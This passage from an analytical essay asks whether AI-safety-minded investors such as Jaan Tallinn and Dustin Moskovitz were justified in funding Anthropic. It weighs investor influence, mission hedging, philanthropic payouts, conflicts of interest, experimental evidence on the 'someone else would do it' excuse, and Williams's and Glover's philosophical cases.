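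Investors responded within days. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration. They mainly wanted to avoid a ban. Several were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

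Anthropic's investors were divided over its standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's two limits but warned that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money.

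This complicates the argument's second premise. Some of the replacement investors supported Anthropic's limits on principle, and those who lobbied the company mostly asked for a settlement. Asking for better diplomacy isn't the same as asking Anthropic to build autonomous weapons, although a settlement might have required it to give up some of its limits.

Anthropic kept both limits. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, but promised to keep looking for a solution. Some investors recognised that he couldn't be seen to give in without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Claude was by then the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store, so refusing the terms had commercial benefits as well as costs.

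The founders, staff and customers explain this outcome better than the safety-minded shareholders do. None of the three news reports names Tallinn or Moskovitz among the investors who contacted the company. If careful people had owned all the other investors' shares, Amodei would have faced less pressure, but he refused the Pentagon's terms anyway. Replacing those investors would have made a visible difference only if he had been close to giving in.

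Amazon's part in the dispute also shows that influence depends little on votes. Its shares carry no vote on general matters, yet Jassy could talk separately to Amodei and Hegseth. When Anthropic came up at his meeting with Hegseth, Jassy declined to take its side. In June, The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* reported another intervention. That doesn't show that his concerns caused the crackdown or were about safety. But an official would listen to the head of Amazon even if Amazon owned no part of Anthropic, and few safety-minded investors have such access.

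### What would private persuasion look like?

The public record probably misses some of what investors do. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing about the Pentagon, and another feared that speaking up would inflame the dispute. They may still have done a good deal in private, but the accounts of such activity came mostly from anonymous sources.

Conflicts are also more likely to leak than quiet persuasion. Reporters heard about the Pentagon talks because a lot of money was at risk and some investors were annoyed. If Muehlhauser had talked Amodei out of a bad idea over lunch in 2022, neither would have had much reason to tell a journalist. Tallinn has declined to disclose what he and Amodei discussed when Amodei was leaving OpenAI, which is when an investor's views could have shaped the company most.

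This doesn't entitle the backers to credit for influence that outsiders can't see. Tallinn doubts that he can move the companies against their will, and his testimony deserves some weight because he would look better if he claimed otherwise. He could still have influenced decisions the founders were undecided about, and he may not know which of his remarks had an effect.

An outsider would need two things to show that a backer changed something: a dated request and evidence that the managers had intended to do something else. A request alone isn't enough, because the founders already agreed with the backers about so much that they might have done the same thing anyway. Board minutes might contain both. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, and lawsuits sometimes reveal more, as OpenAI's dispute with Musk did. Muehlhauser could also describe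 what he argued for, if he is free to.

Backers could make their influence easier to check in future by publishing their concerns about a startup before investing in it. Ellen suggested that Tallinn do this so that prospective employees would know what to watch for and the executives would be easier to hold to account. Outsiders could also compare what an investor asked for with what the company later did, without relying on anyone's memory.

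The most useful Anthropic records would be from the months before the first Claude came out. They could show whether anyone on the board wanted to launch earlier, whether Muehlhauser argued for waiting, and whether the founders had already decided.

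## Do profits spent on AI safety justify the stake?

Even if no backer changed a decision at Anthropic, Tallinn's investment could do good through its profits. He described his policy to Ellen as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety".

Tallinn supported the policy with three claims. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so he doubts that his investments speed them up much. He gives away more when he is richer. And his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly. The first claim is doubtful for Anthropic's 2021 round, which might have been smaller without him. But Ellen, who thought backing the company was a mistake, said the other two claims made sense to him.

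### A hedge against fast progress

In philanthropy, mission hedging means investing in assets that pay off when the cause most needs money. Shares in a successful AI lab should gain most if AI advances quickly, which is also when Tallinn expects the danger to be greatest.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. A dollar of lab shares becomes $1.80 if progress is fast and 20 cents if it is slow, while a dollar in a savings account stays a dollar. Both are worth a dollar on average. Now suppose that safety spending does three units of good per dollar when progress is fast, and one unit when it is slow. The expected good from the shares is

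0.5 × 1.80 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 1 = 2.8,

and from the savings it is

0.5 × 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 2.

The shares do 40 percent more good than the savings account without earning any more on average. But this assumes that a dollar achieves more when progress is fast, which greater danger doesn't guarantee. If fast progress leaves too little time to use the money well, a dollar may achieve less, and in this example the savings account would be the better choice.

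The hedge also depends on which lab succeeds. If a less careful rival overtook Anthropic, the danger might increase while Anthropic's shares lost most of their value. Taken literally, the hedging argument favours shares in the most reckless lab that is likely to win. Tallinn has reduced this risk by spreading his money. Semafor counted more than 100 startups among his investments by 2023, but few of them can have grown as much as Anthropic.

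An investor can also hedge without giving a lab any money. In 2021 Tallinn could have bought shares in Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, on the stock exchange. His money would have gone to another shareholder rather than to Alphabet, but he would have missed Anthropic's much larger gains. The reason to buy new shares in a young lab is therefore the extra return, which has to make up for any help the money gives the lab.

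### What the backers hold and what they have given

Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $18 billion, according to *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026), which gives no source for the figure. The figure is plausible, because Eric Schmidt also invested in the Series A and *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts his stake at about $20 billion. Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026), so $18 billion would be about 1.1 percent of the company.

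That would make Tallinn's stake about 20 times his entire net worth in 2019, which Fortune (2020) reported as $900 million, citing a rival publication's estimate. The New York Times article quoted by Jacobine says only that Moskovitz's stake would be worth billions.

The backers' gifts to AI safety are far smaller. Tallinn makes many of his through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By Ellen's count, the fund's grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn replied that about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear on the fund's list. EA Crux Project, a wiki from the same project as Longterm Wiki, puts his 2024 giving at $51 million, 86 percent of it for AI safety, and his lifetime giving to AI safety at more than $150 million. These figures don't quite fit with Tallinn's reply, because the fund's $41 million is much more than half of $51 million.

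The same wiki reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $4 billion since 2011. About $336 million of this went to AI safety through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The wiki calls that 12 percent of the total, though it is about 8 percent of $4 billion. Even so, the Times describes Moskovitz as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits.

If these figures are roughly right, Tallinn's lifetime giving to AI safety is less than 1 percent of the value of his Anthropic stake. Most of the gain is recent, and he couldn't easily sell the shares before November 2026, so the low percentage doesn't mean he is stingy. But it does mean nearly all the good the policy is supposed to do still lies in the future. If he spent $18 billion over ten years, he would give $1.8 billion a year, about 35 times his reported total for 2024.

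Tallinn's giving hasn't always grown with his wealth. Anthropic's value rose steeply in 2025, but according to EA Crux Project, he distributed $34.33 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year, about 16 percent less than Ellen's figure for 2024. The drop fits what Tallinn told Ellen when asked what limited the fund's grants. He mentioned the difficulty of selling his holdings and the price of cryptocurrency. His giving seems to depend more on the cash he can raise than on the value of his shares, though one year's grants through one fund are weak evidence.

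### Will the money arrive in time?

Tallinn has conceded that his policy doesn't work well if transformative AI arrives very soon, because he can't turn private shares into grants fast enough. Rapid progress makes the shares valuable, but it may also leave too little time to spend the profits.

Selling Anthropic shares before the listing was difficult, but FTX's administrators found buyers for its shares in 2024. Tallinn might have found some too, but he would have given up most of the later gain. The listing doesn't turn the whole stake into cash at once. Early shareholders in a newly listed company usually agree not to sell for some months, to keep a rush of sales from pushing the price down. Selling a large stake gets easier as more people trade the stock. According to Dina, Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December, and funds that track the index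 will then need to own its shares.

The share price may also fall before Tallinn can sell. InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed the next day at $88.91, a fall of a fifth. A fall of that size would take $3.6 billion off an $18 billion stake, which is more than 20 times what he has reportedly given to AI safety in his life.

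After the sale, the money may take years to produce useful work, because a new research group must hire people and they need time to get results. Suppose a donor can either grant $1 at the start of 2022 or invest it and grant $10 at the start of 2028. Each grant pays for two years of work, done at a steady rate. Only work finished before the critical period counts, when people make the decisions that determine whether AI causes a catastrophe.

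| Start of the critical period | Useful work from $1 granted in 2022 | Useful work from $10 granted in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 | $0 |
| 2029 | $1 | $5 |
| 2030 or later | $1 | $10 |

If the critical period begins in 2027, the larger grant achieves nothing. But the donor doesn't know when it will begin. To simplify, suppose the later grant is either fully useful or completely too late, and let *p* be the probability that it is too late. Its expected value is then

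10 × (1 − *p*).

This exceeds $1 as long as *p* is below 90 percent. A tenfold return is therefore a good reason to wait, even for someone who thinks the money will probably arrive too late.

Money granted earlier may also do more good. A researcher trained in 2022 has six years of experience by 2028, and may have trained others. If that makes a dollar granted in 2022 as useful as four granted in 2028, the donor does better to stop waiting once *p* exceeds 60 percent. Tallinn may well be above that threshold, since he expects extinction within a few years if people lose control of AI. His case for having held the shares is weaker the more urgent he thinks the danger is.

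Anthropic's shares, however, gained far more than tenfold. Tallinn's reported stake is worth over 25 times the $704 million that all investors put into the Series A and Series B, and he supplied only part of that. At a 25-fold return, with early dollars still counting fourfold, waiting is better unless *p* exceeds 84 percent. But most startups fail, and nobody could have counted on such a return in 2021. A fair test of the policy has to use the return an investor could have expected at the time.

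Money that arrives late may still be useful. Tallinn says AI is helping to build more AI. If so, it can probably help with safety research too, and a rich donor can buy computing power much faster than she can train people. She can also pay for political campaigns, which sometimes work quickly. Faisal reports that Tallinn also wants a global regulatory framework. If governments agreed to the moratorium he has called for, the critical period would probably come later, and he would have more time to put the profits to good use. But the shares would probably fall, so he would have less to spend.

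### Everyone's hedge pays at once

Tallinn's profits will arrive alongside a great deal of other money from Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their holdings at about $99 billion in October. By the close of the first day's trading, the holdings were worth more than $160 billion, according to InternetUA. The company has also pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund.

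Extra money usually achieves less in a field that already has plenty. Suppose every doubling of total spending on AI safety does the same amount of good. A $100 million gift to a field that has spent $100 million doubles the total. If the donor instead gives $2.5 billion later, when the field has spent $25 billion, she raises the total by only 10 percent, or about 0.14 of a doubling. The later gift is 25 times as large but does about a seventh as much good. These totals are invented, but they show how a donor could multiply her money and still achieve less.

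This matters for the hedge because the donors have all invested in the same company. If Anthropic does badly, Tallinn, Moskovitz and the founders will all have less to give, and if it does very well, they may have more than the AI safety field can use. A donor who expects the others to hold lab shares has a reason to own something else.

How much this weakens Tallinn's case depends on where the founders' money goes. Anthropic's filing describes their pledge as voluntary and revocable, as Sataua notes, and they haven't promised all of it to AI safety. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) says many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and favours global health as well as AI safety. Anthropic's public benefit fund will consider large gifts to ordinary charities and direct payments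 to groups of people, and it may spend some money on AI's effects on jobs. If the founders mostly support other causes, Tallinn's $18 billion would matter much more to AI safety.

More money also does little good if it pays for the wrong things. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's priorities for restricting AI included certifying data centres, limiting the speed of development and creating a global off-switch. Ellen thought these proposals were complicated and easy for labs to evade, and that they put too little pressure on companies. He suggested funding local campaigns against new data centres instead. Tallinn agreed that the priorities badly needed an update and forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one.

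Ellen also asked whether the safety work Tallinn had funded made up for the progress and competition his investments had encouraged. Tallinn accepted that this was a real question and said the fund's advisers often debate whether a grant might do more harm than good. So the profits don't offset, dollar for dollar, any harm from the original investment. Research that makes models more reliable, for example, might also make them easier to sell.

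### Can grantees criticise the company that pays for them?

Some nonprofits that rely on AI safety donors also test Anthropic's models or campaign against its policies. If those donors hold Anthropic shares, a critic's funding may depend on the success of the company it criticises. The problem could grow quickly. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand in the hope of receiving some of the new wealth. An organisation that hopes for a grant may soften its criticism before anyone has promised it money.

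The share price has a fairly small direct effect on a safety organisation's funding. An organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities might get its whole $10 million budget from a donor whose only asset is Anthropic stock. If it publishes a damaging report, the shares fall by 5 percent, and the donor cuts all her grants in proportion, the organisation loses $500,000. This would hurt, but very few reports would move the price that much. But if the report annoys the donor, the organisation could lose all $10 million.

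The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method partly protects grantees from a donor's annoyance. Several advisers estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and the fund combines their estimates to divide up the money. Tallinn contrasts this with traditional philanthropy, where grants are large sums given at someone's discretion. An applicant who offends one adviser can still receive money because of the others' estimates. But all the grants could shrink if the donor's shares fell in value.

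Tallinn and Moskovitz have also given their grantees little reason to think they want Anthropic protected. Both have publicly called for a slowdown or a halt, and Max Tegmark of Tallinn's Future of Life Institute signed the statement calling the company unsafe. This is good evidence that the stakes haven't silenced the best-known critics. It is weaker evidence about small groups with one funder and six months of cash, and nobody can count the criticisms those groups decided not to publish.

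Anthropic's founders and staff are a harder case, because they run the company and own its shares. The employee who wrote down what would make him quit also made a rule not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. A nonprofit could adopt a similar rule about its grants, though outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had followed the rule. A critic of Anthropic can accept Tallinn's money more comfortably than a grant from Dario Amodei.

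The nonprofit that now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic will have more to give if the shares rise. Because its name isn't public, someone reading a report on Claude's safety may have no way to find out whether Anthropic stock helped pay for it. Disclosing this would help readers judge the report for themselves.

Donors could largely end the dependence on the share price by selling their shares as soon as they can and putting the money into a fund that holds none of them. Grantees would then know how much was available, and the money would be ready if the critical period came early, but the donors would lose the hedge.

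## Can investors trust their own judgement that they are the better holders?

Selling early would make a donor's grantees less dependent on the share price, but it would come too late to protect her judgement about whether to invest. Before buying the shares, she had to estimate whether the funding round would fill without her and whether her replacement would be worse, and she stood to make money if she concluded that both were true.

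It wouldn't take much bias to change her decision. Suppose an impartial observer thinks the round has an 80 percent chance of filling anyway, and gives each of the three middle premises a 50 percent chance, conditional on the ones before. Let *M* be the benefit she would produce if those three premises were certain. Ignoring the cost of taking part, the formula in the first section implies that she should decline if the harm from extra money is more than

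(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × 0.5³ × *M* = 0.5 × *M*.

Now suppose she is slightly too generous to herself, and uses 90 percent for the round and 65 percent for each middle premise. Her limit becomes

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × 0.65³ × *M* ≈ 2.5 × *M*.

She would accept about five times as much harm, although none of her estimates looks unreasonable.

### What people do when someone else would do it anyway

Economists call "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested how people behave when their own choice is unlikely to be decisive. The figures below come from an earlier version (Falk and Szech, 2017).

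In Bonn, 124 people, mostly students, each chose alone between saving a mouse and receiving €10 while the mouse was gassed. Another 128 made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others would do. If anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. Of those choosing alone, 46 percent took the money, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups. At least one person in every group took it, so no group saved its mice.

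The mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed, so the experiment saved some of them. The researchers' defence has the same form as Tallinn's, but they could easily check that it was true.

Half of the people in groups saw at least a 10 percent chance that all seven others would spare the mice, the only case in which their own choice mattered. Judging by how people actually chose, the chance was 0.414⁷, or about 0.2 percent. They overestimated how likely their choice was to matter, so they weren't inventing a convenient belief about each other. More of them would probably have taken the money if they had known the true odds.

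In a second experiment, 481 people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When people chose alone, 39.7 percent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation, 58.3 percent kept it. When group members chose in turn, 72.1 percent did, largely because hardly anyone gave once an earlier person had destroyed the donation. Falk and Szech also paid 87 uninvolved people to predict the results. Their estimates were very similar to the participants' own, so having money at stake doesn't seem to have distorted participants' view of what others would do.

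Participants in groups became more selfish after they learned their group's result and chose again. The share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups that chose simultaneously and by 14.2 points in groups that chose in turn, while the share barely changed among people choosing alone. A regular investor in AI labs gets similar feedback, because each funding round that fills easily makes her next investment look more harmless.

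These results don't show that the participants reasoned badly, since someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to refuse €10 if the mice will die regardless. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) gives better, though preliminary, evidence of bias. The researchers asked 2,369 Germans to choose between products such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train ticket with far lower carbon emissions. Telling some participants that seats were still available and that other people faced the same decision had no significant effect on their choices. When the researchers added that someone else might take the flight if the participant didn't, the share choosing it rose by 5.5 percentage points. The same excuse had a similar but less certain effect for cotton shirts, and no significant effect for apples.

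Telling participants instead that their seat might stay empty if they didn't fly had a larger effect, raising the share who chose the flight by 12.1 points. The two excuses contradict each other, since one implies that somebody else will take the seat and the other that nobody will. Yet both made participants more likely to fly and more likely to think that others would. If people will accept either excuse, an investor should be suspicious when she quickly finds one convincing. Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, reports the same pattern in a later version of the study.

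### Can social norms block the excuse?

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied people who could turn down a profitable but selfish deal, knowing that a competitor might then take it. The first version of the paper (2017) reported that people didn't use the replacement excuse where a social norm classed the selfish action as immoral, but where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. The published version concludes only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

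Later work suggests that a norm may not be enough. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) set up markets of ten traders in which every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. They varied how many trades one person could make, with 100 people in each kind of market. When each trader could make only one, 16 percent attempted trades that would earn them a few cents at most. When each could make three, 32 percent did. When any trader could supply the whole market, so that holding back would save no donations, 83 percent did.

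The traders considered cancelling vaccines about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but most did it anyway. Ziegler and colleagues also showed some traders figures from earlier sessions in which many people had traded, and those traders then traded more. This makes it more likely that the belief in replacement caused the behaviour rather than just justifying it afterwards.

Replications of related work are a reason for some caution. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues repeated three well-known studies of excuse-seeking. One was about people who avoid being generous by persuading themselves that others are selfish, much as an investor might exaggerate her replacement's carelessness. Its core finding broadly held up, but the effect was smaller. Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023) re-examined a famous 2013 experiment in which people seemed readier to let a mouse die when they traded in a market.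 They found the same difference but traced it to repeated play, not the market. This doesn't undermine the experiments on decisiveness, which compared single choices, but it shows how easily researchers can misread such data.

In 2021, people who feared AI had no settled norm about funding a lab. Tallinn discussed the question with Yudkowsky and invested, while Wei Dai declined. If the 2017 version of Bartling and Özdemir's result is right, people are most tempted by the replacement excuse, that someone else would do it anyway, when there is no settled norm.

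### From €10 to billions of dollars

Nobody can convert an effect of 13 or 19 percentage points among students into an estimate of how biased Tallinn or Moskovitz was. A student may want the €10, whereas a billionaire who gives away most of his money may care little about another billion. But the possible harm from backing an AI lab is also much greater, and it isn't obvious which difference matters more. The participants were anonymous, while Tallinn has had to answer critics under his own name.

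Participants in these experiments could say only that the harm would happen anyway, because a replacement would do the same thing. Investors also claim that their replacement would be worse, so their investment improves matters. The experiments therefore bear mainly on the first premise and provide little evidence about whether people exaggerate their own virtue as shareholders.

Falk and Szech also made the donation larger than the cash, so that participants couldn't plausibly keep the €10 to spend it on a better cause. Tallinn's route to doing good through his investment proceeds depends on this possibility. His shares are now worth many times what he paid, so he may well be able to do more good with them than with the original money. But a selfish investor could give the same justification, and for years nobody could tell the two investors apart.

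The biggest difference between the participants and investors may be feedback. Participants earned a euro or two for correctly guessing what others had chosen, and some then saw how their group had done. An investor who joins a round never finds out whether it would have filled without her. Tallinn and Midha still give conflicting accounts of the 2021 market, and neither loses anything if he is wrong. So the lack of self-serving beliefs in the laboratory is only mildly reassuring about investors.

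### Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI offered no profit, but people can be biased by friendship as well as money. In its 2017 write-up, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties mattered because the foundation relied on its advisers. It wanted to work closely with a company or nonprofit at the forefront of AI research, and it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It didn't name these advisers, but if they included Amodei and Christiano, then two OpenAI researchers helped it decide that OpenAI was worth funding. However, the foundation also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations.

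OpenAI staff reviewed the write-up before publication, perhaps only to correct errors, but this gave readers another reason to doubt that the assessment was independent. The foundation did not report that Karnofsky had stood aside from the decision, even though the grant would put him on OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy regarded some of this closeness as an advantage. It expected the existing relationships and their shared location in San Francisco to help the two organisations communicate productively. It also thought that OpenAI's leaders largely shared its values. The organisations had once disagreed about whether spreading AI widely would make it safer, but by 2017 the foundation knew of no clear disagreements.

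It is hard to judge from a lab's publications whether its leaders are careful, and someone who has lived with a researcher for years knows things that an outside evaluator can't easily discover. But the same person would also find it painful to conclude that his friend's employer was dangerous. The foundation's personal knowledge also turned out to be about the wrong people. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Christiano had all left OpenAI by 2021, and the foundation had disclosed no tie to Altman, whose conduct later mattered most.

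A critic in the online discussion of the grant quoted the disclosure and argued that objective third parties should re-examine every major decision Karnofsky and Christiano had taken part in. The critic complained that the people responsible had faced no consequences. Disclosure doesn't impose any, and it lets readers discount the foundation's reasoning only after the foundation has made its decision and committed the money.

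Disclosures also go out of date. Another participant pointed out that Amodei and Christiano had probably signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI when they left. Funders who relied on them might have heard too little bad news, though the participant doubted that this had misdirected grants. When someone raised the subject in 2022, Karnofsky replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used such agreements and that he hadn't signed one.

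Others thought the critic had misidentified the problem. One asked who the completely objective third parties would be, a fair question given how many of the field's experts Open Philanthropy funded. Another blamed the belief, common in the field, that they should build superhuman AI but do it well. This belief was attractive because it spared them a choice between risking extinction and giving up the benefits they hoped to see. Someone with no friends at OpenAI could have held it just as strongly, and disclosing conflicts of interest would not have revealed it.

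Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership partly by whether it had changed the foundation's own thinking. Such a change could mean that the foundation had learned something from working with experts, or that it had grown too fond of them to disagree.

### Recusal

Recusal, or standing aside from decisions in which one has a conflict of interest, goes further than disclosure because it takes away the conflicted person's vote. Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board partly for this reason, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after his wife co-founded a competitor.

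Investors who want influence lose the power that justified their stake if their director steps aside over a conflict of interest, but a conflicted director who stays may judge badly. The board seat was most of what Open Philanthropy hoped to get for its $30 million, and one participant in the discussion thought that losing it had destroyed the value of the deal.

Recusal also doesn't affect the original decision to invest. Because Tallinn wasn't on Anthropic's board, he didn't have to weigh the company's interests against those of his nonprofit, but he had already decided to invest. And the person who takes over often comes from the same circle. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy and Toner used to, so both probably shared many of the assumptions of the people they stood in for.

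### Giving the shares away

Moskovitz and Tuna tried a stronger safeguard in early 2025, when they gave up their personal profit by transferring their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. The New York Times article quoted by Jacobine calls this unusual. The transfer came almost four years after the Series A, so it couldn't have made their decision to invest more impartial, but it could have affected what they said and did about Anthropic afterwards.

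How much of Moskovitz and Tuna's incentive the transfer removed depends on what they would otherwise have done with the money. A donor who expects to gain $1 billion might plan to give away $950 million and keep $50 million. If she transfers the shares to a charity, she loses the $50 million, but the causes she cares about still gain if the price rises. She may want that more than anything she could buy for herself. Moskovitz and Tuna had already given away billions, so private spending was probably never their main reason for wanting the shares to do well.

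If the nonprofit spends its gains on AI safety, the couple's attachment to the cause could make them more forgiving of Anthropic. Defending a company to fund research that might prevent a catastrophe can feel responsible, without the shame someone might feel about doing it for personal gain. The couple may also still influence what the nonprofit does with the stake, and even after the transfer they would presumably like to have been right in 2021.

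A better safeguard for the original decision would be to ask people with no stake, before the round, how likely it is to fill and who would fill it. Falk and Szech did something similar with their 87 observers. The investor could then explain in writing why she disagreed with the outside estimates. Nobody could score the estimates for a round she joined, but forecasters could build a record on rounds that other safety-minded investors declined. This would help less with the second premise, because even a disinterested observer would struggle to predict how an unknown shareholder will behave.

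### Does criticising Anthropic show independence?

Tallinn and Moskovitz have both publicly criticised Anthropic or its pace while their stakes were worth billions, which is the best evidence that owning the shares hasn't compromised their judgement. Moskovitz did so on the day the shares began trading, when a loyal shareholder would have kept quiet.

Tallinn's case is stronger, because Moskovitz had already given up his personal profit. If Tallinn's stake is worth the reported $18 billion, a 5 percent fall would cost him $900 million, and the halt to training that he wants would probably cause a much bigger fall. He has also moved towards supporting government intervention. Holzmann found a tendency in the other direction. When a second consumer could replace a participant's purchases, support for a carbon price fell by five points, but only if the revenue went to the general state budget.

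A critic risks little, however, if he doesn't expect his criticism to change anything. Anthropic's shares opened well above the offering price on the day Moskovitz spoke, and Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. The Times also describes Moskovitz as putting some distance between himself and the company, which an investor who regretted nothing might still do to protect his reputation.

The criticism is also mostly about what Anthropic and its rivals are doing now, whereas the bias that matters for the argument concerns the decision to invest. Neither man has publicly concluded that he was wrong to invest. Tallinn says it isn't obvious that the world would be better if he had declined. That may be true, but it is also what a biased investor would find easiest to believe. The traders studied by Ziegler and colleagues disapproved of the trades they were making, so an investor could sincerely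 disapprove of the AI race and still have used the replacement excuse to join it.

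## Does a worse replacement make taking part permissible?

Suppose an investor is unbiased, and right that someone worse would otherwise have bought her shares. Philosophers still disagree about whether that makes it acceptable for her to help fund something she thinks is dangerous.

### George the chemist

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he says the laboratory will carry on regardless, and if George refuses, the job will go to a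 man without his scruples who will probably pursue the research more zealously. He wants to help George partly because this other man alarms him.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm that follow from them, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought a utilitarian would find this answer obvious, but he thought the answer was wrong.

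Williams's objection concerns integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and their actions are their own partly because they come from those commitments. A utilitarian treats George's opposition to chemical weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, which he must give up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome. On this view, George has to help make weapons because his rival is zealous. Williams thought it absurd to ask a man to set aside his deepest convictions for that reason. He wanted to keep the ordinary idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than equally responsible for whatever we fail to prevent.

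A safety-minded investor is in a similar position, but George has a better case in one respect, because he would slow the research simply by working less eagerly. A dollar from Tallinn buys as much computing power as a dollar from someone who has never thought about AI risk, so Tallinn has to do good through his behaviour as a shareholder or through how he uses his profits.

The investor also needs the deal less than George needs the job, since a billionaire doesn't depend on shares in a lab to support a family. If George changes his mind and resigns, the laboratory loses his skills, but if the investor sells her shares, the lab keeps the money she paid for them.

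The strength of the integrity objection against an investor depends on what she is committed to. If she has resolved never to help build dangerous AI, buying the shares breaks that resolution. Tallinn could reply that he is committed to preventing a catastrophe and invested for that reason. George could say something similar, since one of Williams's own examples of a commitment is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare, and a man devoted to abolition might take the job to slow the research down.

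Williams allowed that taking part in something terrible can sometimes be right. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should do it. An investor who fears human extinction may conclude that she has an even stronger reason to take part, because far more is at stake. But Jim can see the people who will die if he refuses, while the investor is guessing both that her refusal would do harm and that her money would prevent it.

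### What a refusal changes

Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist much like George in a 1975 essay, whose Polish translation is *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). Glover thought consequences should decide such cases. According to the teaching notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he held that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference. But he denied that "someone else will do it" is enough to show that an act makes no difference, because a refusal has side effects.

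One side effect of turning down the weapons job is that the scientist can do something better with his time, such as working on a vaccine. His rival probably didn't choose jobs for their social value, so if the rival loses the weapons job he may do nothing especially useful instead. Similarly, the money an investor puts into a lab could have paid for safety research straight away, while a venture firm's money almost certainly wouldn't have.

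The firm she displaces also keeps its cash. It may invest the money in a different startup, perhaps a rival lab with less interest in safety. In that case she has given one company a more scrupulous shareholder but helped to finance its competitor. Nobody has traced where the money that Tallinn displaced went, if he displaced any, but the case for trying to "displace money that doesn't care" depends partly on where that money goes next.

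Glover also argued that a respected scientist who takes the job makes weapons research look more respectable to his colleagues. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, whereas a rival who fails to get the job will only complain about the lack of work. This is a problem for the safety-minded investor, because people may well take Tallinn's investment as a sign that a lab is safe, while few would take a venture fund's that way. His reputation for caution makes him look like a better shareholder, but it also makes his backing more valuable to the lab.

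The scientist's character may also suffer. If he plans to work as slowly as he can without losing his job, he has to deceive his employer for years, and Glover doubted that he could confine the dishonesty to one part of his life. Investors face less of this risk because they needn't hide their views. Tallinn, for example, has called for a halt to training while reportedly holding billions of dollars of Anthropic shares. But he risks looking like a hypocrite, and Glover thought that looking like one would weaken the scientist's protests too.

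Glover admitted that these side effects won't always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept. Someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would have much more influence by refusing. In the small community of people worried about AI, Tallinn and Moskovitz are closer to Russell, and someone with $1,000 of Anthropic shares is closer to the obscure scientist.

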